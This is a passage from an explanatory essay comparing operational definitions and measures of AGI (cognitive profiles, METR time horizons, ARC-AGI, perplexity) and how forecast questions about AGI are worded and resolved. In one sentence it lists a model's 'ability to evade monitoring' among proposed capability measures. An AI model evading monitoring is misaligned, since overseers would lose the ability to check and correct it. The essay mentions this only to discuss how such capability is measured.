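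Testers give the system a varied set of tasks for each faculty. They keep the questions private, so that the answers can't have been in the system's training data, and an outside party audits the tasks and the results. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large sample of people, and calculate what percentage of those people the system beat on each faculty. The result is ten percentiles, one for each faculty, which are not combined into a single score.

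In 2023, Morris and colleagues compared AI systems with skilled adults, but Burnell and colleagues now compare them with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. A model at the 50th percentile on the new scale could easily fall short of "Competent" on the old one.

In another way, the new standard is stricter than it looks. Most people in the sample would fail it, even though it sounds like "as good as the average person". Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median on all ten faculties matches at least half of the sample, but that is true only of each faculty separately. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. Human abilities tend to be correlated, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a normal distribution, only one person in 11 would be.

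Burnell and colleagues present only hypothetical profiles of AI systems, because good tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition mostly don't exist yet. They also concede that researchers still have to show how a weakness in one faculty affects real work.

Tools also complicate testing. A question about the Congress of Vienna no longer tests a system's memory if the system can search the internet, but testers who forbid searching are testing a different system from the one people use. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system and give the people it is compared with the same tools. This is fair, but it makes it harder to say which faculty a task measures.

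### One score from ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does give a total score. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of test results by looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted these tests for AI and sorted them into ten domains worth 10% each. A system that scores 100% is an AGI under this definition.

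| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

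A third of the 30-point gain came from seeing and hearing. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, but someone who wants to know whether AI can do research might give seeing and hearing much less weight than reasoning. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. The scores date from October 2025, and AI has improved a lot since then.

A sum can conceal a disabling weakness. Consider two imaginary systems:

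| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 9% |
| Each of the other nine domains | 10% | 9% |
| Total | 90% | 90% |

System B is slightly below a well-educated adult at everything and could probably learn most desk jobs. System A does brilliant work each day, but by the next morning it retains no memory of its colleagues, its instructions or its mistakes. No employer would consider the two equally close to a human worker.

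The geometric mean would separate them. It is the tenth root of the product of the ten domain scores, each written as a fraction of full marks. System B still gets 90%, but System A gets zero. This formula is too strict, because GPT-4 and GPT-5 would also get zero, so it wouldn't show any of the progress between them. It also doesn't account for ways around a weakness. For example, a system with no long-term memory can keep written notes, which may serve nearly as well for some jobs.

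The better reply is that the problem disappears at 100%, because each domain contributes at most 10% and a system therefore needs full marks in all ten. Hendrycks and colleagues also publish the ten scores next to the total. Quoting "57% of the way to AGI" on its own is misleading because it implies that the remaining 43 points are all equally hard.

Another objection, which is harder to answer, is that two careful people could give the same model different scores. Hendrycks and colleagues specify what to test but not a fixed dataset, and they say anyone can assess a system by hand, using the best evaluations available at the time. The lack of a fixed dataset does make it harder for companies to train for the test. Burnell and colleagues also complain that existing efforts, including this one, lack robust comparisons with human performance. To find out how "a well-educated adult" scores,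 a tester would have to recruit such people.

### Time horizons

In 2023 the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested describing AGI by the length of the tasks it can do. He called a system a *t*-AGI if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each one. A one-second AGI only has to do what people do at a glance, such as recognising an object in a picture. A one-hour AGI can sit exams, and a one-month AGI can write a large piece of software. Researchers can then ask how long *t* has become instead of whether AGI exists. But Ngo didn't specify a set of tasks, so his definition doesn't yet provide a test.

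METR has the best-known test of a similar idea. It times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and then runs a model on the same tasks and records how often it succeeds. Models usually succeed at tasks that take people a few minutes and fail more often as the tasks get longer. METR fits a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S, to the results:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* × log₂(*h* / *t*)

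Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes people, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero, so the chance of success is 50%.

People who want to rely on a model usually need better than 50% odds of success. Suppose the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length. For 80% success, *p* / (1 − *p*) is 4, and ln 4 is 1.386. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the task has to be 2.31 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon. Since 2 to the power 2.31 is about 5, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

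A comment on *tdko's shortform*, a forum thread, gives GPT-5's 50% horizon as 137 minutes. With a slope of 0.6, its other horizons would be much shorter:

| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Length of task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | All of it | 137 minutes |
| 80% | About 1/5 | 28 minutes |
| 90% | About 1/13 | 11 minutes |
| 99% | About 1/200 | 41 seconds |

The last row is the least trustworthy, because a few faulty tasks would be enough to keep any model below 99%. According to the same comment, GPT-5 could have reached 161 minutes if there had been no spurious failures. The 80% horizon also depends on the slope. If the slope were 0.3 instead of 0.6, the 80% horizon would be only about 1/25 of the 50% horizon, so two models with the same 50% horizon could differ greatly in reliability.

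Horizons have grown fast. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* puts the horizon of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT in 2022, at 36 seconds and that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from late 2025, at more than two hours, at least 200 times as long. METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* reports that horizons for more recent models double about every three and a half months, or grow about tenfold a year.

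In 2026 METR's test began to run out of long tasks. According to tokenfeed's *the benchmarks have blinked first*, METR could not reliably measure an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. Longer tasks are expensive to produce because METR has to find skilled people and pay them for days or weeks of work on each one.

A two-hour time horizon refers to how long the tasks take humans, and the model may need only minutes. A horizon of that length doesn't make the model a two-hour AGI in Ngo's sense, because METR's tasks cover a small part of cognitive work and the model fails half of its attempts at two-hour tasks.

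*Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* raises the deeper objection that METR's tasks differ in more than length. The short ones tend to be easy, such as a web search, while the long ones need specialised knowledge of machine learning. A model could therefore extend its horizon by learning more about machine learning, without getting any better at staying on track during a long task. METR could reply that real jobs have the same mixture, since people rarely spend a week on something that needs no expertise. That is a good defence of the horizon as a forecast of useful work in software, but a weaker one if the horizon is meant to measure a single underlying ability.

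*The Autonomous Agency Scale* points out that METR also measures only what a system does after someone has given it a task. A model with a very long horizon might never start anything by itself.

### Learning unfamiliar puzzles

François Chollet argues against measuring intelligence by skill. A program can become good at a task because its makers built in the right knowledge or gave it enormous amounts of practice, and neither makes it better at learning the next task. Deep Blue's skill at chess, for example, didn't help it with any other task. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it has had.

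His test, ARC-AGI, consists of puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids of coloured squares, and an unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. One rule might be "fill every closed shape with yellow" and another "move the smallest object to the bottom". The rules change from puzzle to puzzle, so solving one helps little with the next.

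People solve these puzzles with ease. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the private set. The competition limited entrants' computing power, and commercial models with much larger budgets have since done far better on the same version, so the figure doesn't show how well the best current AI can do. The organisers have also developed a third version, in which a system has to explore small games without instructions and work out the goal.

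The percentage of puzzles solved doesn't measure efficiency, however. If one system solves 30% of the puzzles without having seen anything like them, and another solves 60% after practising on a million similar ones, the second scores higher, but the first may well be more intelligent by Chollet's definition. To compare them properly, testers would have to measure how much relevant experience each had, and nobody knows how to do this for a model trained on much of the internet.

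The organisers reduce the problem by keeping the puzzles secret and reporting the cost of each answer. A system that needs thousands of dollars of computing for a child's puzzle is evidently not learning efficiently. But a high score is still harder to interpret than a low one. A system that fails at puzzles ordinary people find easy lacks some ability that they have, while one that succeeds may have that ability, or its makers may have found a way to do without it for this kind of puzzle. Puzzles with coloured grids also don't cover the whole of human cognition, as Burnell and colleagues point out.

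### Perplexity

The newest proposal is from Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who suggested on 30 November 2026 that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they suggest perplexity as a shared measure, which doesn't involve any tasks and which they call OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be or who would check that companies kept to it.

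The idea comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence* by Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist. He describes modern AI as mostly harnessing the intelligence that comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. He thinks tracking how well models predict is key to understanding progress.

A language model reads part of a text and gives a probability to every token (usually a word or part of a word) that could come next. Testers look at the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and they repeat this for each of the *N* tokens in a text that the model has never seen. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms:

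loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. It is roughly the number of equally likely options that would leave someone as uncertain as the model is. A perfect predictor has a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

OpenAI's figures, as overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists them, include a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Assuming natural logarithms:

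- At a loss of 0.99, perplexity is *e*^0.99, or about 2.69. The model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%.
- At a loss of 0.76, perplexity is *e*^0.76, or about 2.14. The typical probability was about 47%.

This small difference per token compounds over a sequence. Over ten tokens, the later model, which solves open problems, gives the correct sequence about ten times the probability that GPT-3.5 does, and over 20 tokens about a hundred times.

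*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, finds that the loss OpenAI measured on its own unpublished code fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the older rate and less than five months at the newer one.

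Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He welcomes the data and calls loss "an excellent research tool", useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he has three objections to basing a limit on it.

First, it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures he cites, which set loss against Anthropic's own index of capability:

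| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but very different abilities. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss, though their index scores rise from 130 to 140.

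Kaplan's second objection is that companies can move the number by changing the makeup of the training or the format of the test. His third is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he warns "may be a more dangerous path" (quoted in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, a 2026 article in The Rupture Brief). He would use several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also raises the possibility of placing outside evaluators inside the companies.

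The first objection is the best supported. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, though GPT-5.2 was released nearly three years later and is far more capable.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on another capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it does, especially once companies have a reason to look for improvements that don't lower perplexity.

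Perplexity wouldn't be hard to manipulate either. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text is infinite, yet it could be arbitrarily capable.

Even honest companies can't easily compare their figures, since each tests on its own code and splits text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, each with a total loss of 297. If one splits the file into 300 tokens and the other into 250, their losses per token are 0.99 and 1.19. Researchers can correct for the difference in tokens, as Ivanov did, but they still have to test the models on the same text. Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that it had little unseen text to test on.

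OpenAI has a partial answer. By Kaplan's own account, Pachocki's limits would rest on loss "and other measurements", so they need not depend on perplexity alone. Perplexity also has an advantage over training compute, because it improves (falls) when a company finds a more efficient way to train, while the count of arithmetic operations stays the same or goes down.

But Altman and Brockman want to limit how far AI exceeds human ability, and a loss of 0.70 doesn't correspond to any level of human ability. Someone would have to test which abilities appear at which loss, and the answer would change whenever reinforcement learning improved. Perplexity therefore fails as a definition of superintelligence, though it seems well worth publishing as one gauge of how fast pretraining is advancing.

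### Whether benchmarks measure general ability

Apart from perplexity, all these proposals depend on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A benchmark has *construct validity* if it measures the ability its name suggests. Two common reasons a benchmark might lack it, according to Burnell and colleagues, are that its tasks fail to isolate the ability and that the model saw the answers during training. They add that a model can give very different results when it repeats the same task, so a single run may also be misleading.

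MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, shows how a benchmark becomes less useful as models improve. The newsletter Understanding AI traces the scores from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 by 2023 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. Companies then mostly stopped reporting MMLU scores. Because the test had almost no room left to record an improvement, the four-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 doesn't mean that AI barely improved in two years.

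One response is to combine many benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this statistically, much as IQ combines different tests, so that harder benchmarks can measure progress once models have mastered the easier ones. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index has grown about 90% faster since April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. These look like two independent measurements of the same acceleration.

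*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* questions whether the two measures are independent. Companies choose what to train for partly by looking at benchmarks, so both measures may have risen because models got better at the kinds of tasks in benchmarks. The acceleration could still be real, but the agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence for it than it appears.

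The same post argues that none of these measures has a meaningful unit. Suppose your chance of beating someone on a mathematics test rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88%. These are equal steps in log-odds, from 0 to 1 to 2, but you may not have learned the same amount of mathematics in each. Likewise, a rise from 130 to 140 on a capability index may not be the same improvement as a rise from 140 to 150. This criticism affects rankings of models much less, but statements that AI is "twice as capable", or that progress has doubled in speed, depend on the choice of scale.

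Benchmarks are also becoming less useful for showing what models can't do. Several companies justify releasing a model partly by showing that its dangerous abilities are below some level, and a test that the model passes completely can't show that. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* suggests giving models problems that nobody has solved, such as the open problems in the FrontierMath collection. No answer key exists, so none can leak into the training data, and a correct solution is strong evidence of ability. Failure is much less informative, though, because the best human mathematicians have failed at these problems too.

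All the proposals so far leave out something that another one measures:

| Proposal | What it measures | Human comparison group | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | Performance and generality | Skilled adults | A fixed set of tasks, degrees of generality |
| Burnell and colleagues' profiles | Ten cognitive faculties | Adults with at least a secondary education | Results for real systems, performance in actual jobs |
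| Hendrycks and colleagues' score | Ten cognitive domains, added together | A well-educated adult | Physical skills, specialised work, how much a single weakness matters |
| Ngo's *t*-AGI | The length of task at which AI beats experts | Most experts, given time *t* | A set of tasks to test it on |
| METR's time horizon | The length of task a model completes at a stated success rate | Skilled people, who supply the task times | Most work outside software, self-initiated action |
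| ARC-AGI | Solving unfamiliar puzzles | People who can solve the puzzles | Prior experience, most other abilities |
| Perplexity | Prediction of unseen text | None | Reinforcement learning, any link to human level |

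## Putting the term into a forecast question

An operational definition of AGI lets people check whether an existing system qualifies, but forecasters have to apply it to systems that nobody has built yet. A small change in wording can shift their forecasts by decades, so a date for AGI means little without the exact question forecasters were asked.

### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The best-known evidence comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in one of six leading AI journals and conferences in the previous year. Grace and colleagues asked them when machines would outdo people at everything, and described that future in two ways.

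One question, which 1,714 researchers answered, was about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other, which 774 answered, was about "full automation of labor", which exists "when all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation counts as fully automatable once machines can do it without help, at a lower cost than people and to a higher standard. Respondents to both questions had to think about "feasibility, not adoption" and ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service.

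Respondents gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves:

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 2027 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labor | 2037 | 2116 |

The 50% dates are 69 years apart, although the questions describe nearly the same thing. If machines can do every task in a surgeon's working day better and more cheaply than the surgeon, they can presumably do the surgeon's job. Full automation might therefore come before HLMI, but it could hardly come decades later. Yet the 2016 and 2022 surveys also found a gap of more than 60 years. In the 2016 survey, 352 researchers collectively put full automation 122 years away, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

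Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Before the question about full automation, respondents had to estimate when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing particular jobs may have made the obstacles more vivid. The word "occupation" may also have made respondents think of physical work more than "task" did, or they may have thought about adoption despite the instructions. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, but this difference could explain a 69-year gap only if many of them expected a catastrophe.

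Quoting only the 50% dates also makes the disagreement look larger than it is, since the 10% dates are ten years apart. Between 2037 and 2116, the probability of full automation rises by 40 percentage points, or about half a point a year. At that rate, lowering the probability by ten points delays the forecast date by 20 years. The same change would delay an HLMI date by only about five years, because that probability rises by two points a year.

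The format of the question affects the forecast even when the definition stays the same. Grace and colleagues gave half the respondents fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked for the years. They gave the other half fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked for the probabilities. The chance of HLMI reached 50% in 17 years according to people who supplied years, and in 34 years according to people who supplied probabilities. Nobody knows which format gives more accurate forecasts, so Grace and colleagues weighted them equally to get the published date of 2047. With only one format, the survey could have reported a date around 2040 or 2057.

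The survey is now three years old, so its results predate most of the progress described in earlier sections. Researchers' opinions were already changing quickly then. The 50% date for HLMI moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

Two surveys can also mean different things by "HLMI". For a 2019 survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) used it to mean "human-level machine intelligence" and required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. This is a much lower bar than requiring them to do every task, and many separate machines can meet the definition together.

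### Expert panels since then

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, has run a more regular survey since 2025, questioning experts and members of the public every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the project, known as LEAP. For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the panel consisted of 277 experts (computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and think-tank researchers), 58 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments) and 1,022 members of the public.

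LEAP's eighth round, in April and May 2026, included a question about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* says that an AGI must be commercially available and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The definition also limits running costs, to five times the cost of a human according to Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. Few definitions of AGI are this specific. The experts' median date was 2050.

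That date is easy to misread because it assumes AGI arrives before 2100. Panelists first gave the probability that it would, and then the year they expected if it did. Suppose a panelist gives an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100 and, if it does, an even chance that it arrives by 2050. Their overall probability of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%.

The question counts AGI as having "arrived" when more than half of LEAP's panelists agree that it exists. This avoids relying on a single test that might go out of date, but it delays resolution until enough experts have noticed and changed their minds. The panelists might also vote according to their own idea of AGI instead of the question's long definition.

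A similar rule caused a mistake in the first LEAP report. LEAP had described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panelists would later choose each description as the best match. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios, then revised the report after readers objected (see the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*). The two quantities can be very different. Someone who answers "30% will choose rapid" might think there is a 30% chance of progress so rapid that everyone agrees about it, or might be certain that progress will be moderate and expect 30% of the panel to misjudge it.

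One reader also complained that even the description of "slow progress" amounted to AGI or something close to it, leaving real sceptics with no option that matched their view.

At the other extreme, the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* ended its 2026 predictions with just "AGI 2027". Lee points out that the prediction doesn't define AGI, although Benaich grades his predictions every year. He judged two of the previous year's ten right, five partly right and three wrong. Without a definition, nobody can say in advance what would make "AGI 2027" right, partly right or wrong.

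Better wording doesn't make forecasters more reliable. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters, all of whom had moved their dates earlier in recent years, and concludes that none is especially trustworthy. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months took six to 18 months. These underestimates are a reason to suspect that LEAP's median of 2050 is too late, though Todd's evidence concerns shorter-term forecasts.

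### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has two much-quoted questions about when somebody will build, test and announce a "general" AI. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, opened the easier one. The stricter one is Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*. In each, a single system has to do everything on a list:

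| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Score at least 90% on a test of common-sense reading, and reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam | Score at least 75% in every subject of the MMLU exam and 90% on average |
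| Practical skill | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a complicated model car from written instructions |
| Programming | Nothing | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in a benchmark called APPS at the first attempt |

For the easier question, the system must read the SAT from images of its pages and have fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data. The rule about a single system is meant to stop a developer from bundling a chess program, a chatbot and a game player under one name.

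The median forecasts have moved very differently:

| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |
| Early December 2026 | No newer figure | April 2030 |

Neither question has resolved; Metaculus still listed the easier one as open in October 2026 and the stricter one as open in December. In a year of rapid progress, the forecast date for "general" AI moved about two and a half years earlier, but the date for "weakly general" AI hardly changed, and in the middle of the year it had slipped to June 2028. The most likely explanation is that the remaining obstacles to resolving the easier question have little to do with how capable AI is.

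People argue about the criteria. In *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a market on the play-money betting site Manifold, one user bet against the milestone because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the rule about a single system. The market also required industry experts to agree that the milestone had been reached, and another user refused to bet because they considered such experts biased. In a tiny Manifold market about the stricter question, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, bettors gave a 76% chance that the market's creator would judge the first system to satisfy that question unworthy of the name "AGI".

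### Criteria that miss the ability

A system can fail a criterion even if it has the ability that the criterion was meant to indicate. For example, the mathematics requirement for weakly general AI sets a limit of ten SAT exams in the training data, which was supposed to ensure that a system could reason and hadn't just memorised old papers. But companies now train language models on much of the internet, which contains far more than ten SAT exams. Even a model that can solve open problems in mathematics would therefore fail this requirement, or at least nobody could show that it passed. The Loebner competition hasn't taken place since 2019, and a company with a sufficiently capable system has little reason to spend 100 hours on a video game from 1984 to settle a forecast question.

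A system could also pass a requirement without having the general ability it is meant to test. A laboratory could train a robot on thousands of model kits until it assembled the car perfectly, even if it couldn't wire a plug. A model might do well on MMLU and APPS because the answers were in its training data. The other requirements make it harder to pass this way, but Longterm Wiki notes that a system could meet all of them and still be unable to act independently enough to replace a worker. None of them requires anything like keeping a project on track for a month.

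Forecasters can add a third kind of error by answering a question's title without reading its criteria. Someone who thinks "AGI" means a machine that can do any job might enter 2040 for a question that a much weaker system would settle. The published median then mixes forecasts of when the criteria will be met with forecasts based on what people took the title to mean.

### The AI Futures Project's milestones

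The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, mostly avoids these problems by not forecasting "AGI" as such. Its best-known work is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario the group tried to make as concrete and quantitative as possible because claims about the future are often vague. One milestone in the scenario was the *superhuman coder*, an AI that does the coding work of the best engineer at an AI company, but faster, and cheaply enough for the company to run many copies. Briefly's *Forecast* puts the number of copies at 30 times the number of human engineers.

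The group has since switched to a slightly weaker milestone, the *Automated Coder*. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines it as the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The change is easy to miss. Briefly's date of February 2032 for a superhuman coder, for example, seems to have been the group's date for an Automated Coder.

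An Automated Coder also need not automate all coding. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes it as "full automation of coding", but the definition only compares AI without engineers to engineers without AI. Suppose a company's engineers alone could write one unit of software a month, its AI alone could write three, and together they could write ten. The company would rather lose the engineers than the AI, so it has an Automated Coder, but firing the engineers would cut its output by 70%.

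Definitions of this type are useful because a company making such a choice has to consider reliability, cost and every awkward task, without anyone having to list the tasks. But no company will actually make the choice, so outsiders have to infer what it would prefer.

A milestone defined by usefulness can also be easier to forecast. The group originally used METR's time horizons, but nobody could say what horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder. In August 2026 it added a method based on how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo's middle estimates were that:

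- AI currently made coding twice as fast.
- An Automated Coder would make it 20 times as fast.
- The speed-up minus one (since a speed-up of one means no help at all) doubled every five months.

The speed-up minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.25 doublings (log₂ 19), or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. A critic can now object to a particular number. For example, if AI currently made coding only 1.5 times as fast, it would take one more doubling, and the date would move to October 2028.

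The forecasts themselves have swung back and forth. The model of December 2025 put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous one. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The latest change came on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which concentrates on two later milestones:

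| Milestone | Meaning | Forecast, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The main reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly thanks to AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Under even their most aggressive model, the chance of this by November had been less than 4%. Their simple extrapolations suggested that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They published quickly because they thought the matter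 was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though probably none that would change the main conclusions.

Even this group's definitions have changed slightly. In August, the AI Futures Project used "AGI" in its charts for Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which it defined as AI *at least as good as* top experts at virtually all *cognitive* tasks. Its November definition requires AI to be *better* than top experts at virtually all *tasks*, though the project also describes the milestone as the ability to automate all white-collar work. The differences are small, but an AI without robots could meet the August definition and fail a literal reading of the November one.

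News reports leave out much more of the detail. Nine days after the November update, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought "superintelligent AI" might arrive as soon as the next year. In the AI Futures Project's vocabulary, superintelligence is *much* better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a higher bar than either milestone in the table. Readers who see only "superintelligent" can't tell which of the three the experts meant.

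Concrete milestones let readers check a forecast before its final date, which they couldn't do with a prediction of just "AGI in 2027". *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in AI 2027, a scenario Lifland and Kokotajlo co-wrote. They later raised the figure to 75%.

### How to write a question that can be resolved

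AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, according to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. He also complains about prediction sites that trip people up with their resolution criteria. A skilled forecaster, human or not, can't rescue a question that nobody knows how to settle. The following steps avoid most of the trouble described above:

1. Decide which consequence matters, such as job losses or faster AI research, and pick the ability that would bring it about.
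2. State the tasks, the human comparison group, the share of tasks, the success rate and the cost. Give the comparison group a year, as LEAP does, because professionals in later years will have better AI to help them.
3. State whether the system has to be feasible, exist, be on sale or be in wide use.
4. Name the judges, the evidence they may use and the deadline. Include a rule for what happens if a test disappears or nobody runs it.
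5. Imagine a system that passes without having the ability, and one that has the ability but fails. If either is easy to imagine, change the wording.
6. Write down any assumption, such as no deliberate slowdown. Ask some forecasters for years and others for probabilities, to see how much the format matters.
7. Add an easier milestone that will resolve within about a year. Redwood Research wished that Anthropic had made such intermediate predictions on the way to its forecast of "powerful AI".

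Someone worried about office jobs might start with this draft: "Before 1 January 2029, will an AI system on general sale complete at least 90% of 300 remote work assignments as well as a professional at the 90th percentile, for no more than the professional's fee?" Under the resolution criteria, a named institute would draw the assignments from 30 occupations, keep them secret and have clients compare the results without knowing who did the work. If the institute hadn't run the test by the deadline, three named judges would decide from other evidence whether a system would have passed.

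Step 5 exposes a weakness in this draft. If every assignment takes an afternoon, a system could pass without being able to hold a job, because jobs require people to remember last month's decisions. The writer could require 50 of the assignments to last at least a month, but the test would then cost more, making it more likely that nobody will run it and the judges will have to decide.

### How to compare two forecasts

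When two forecasts use different terms, much of the apparent disagreement may disappear once someone checks four things:

1. Which number each forecaster gives. It could be the most likely year, the median or the average.
2. When they made the forecast, and on what assumptions.
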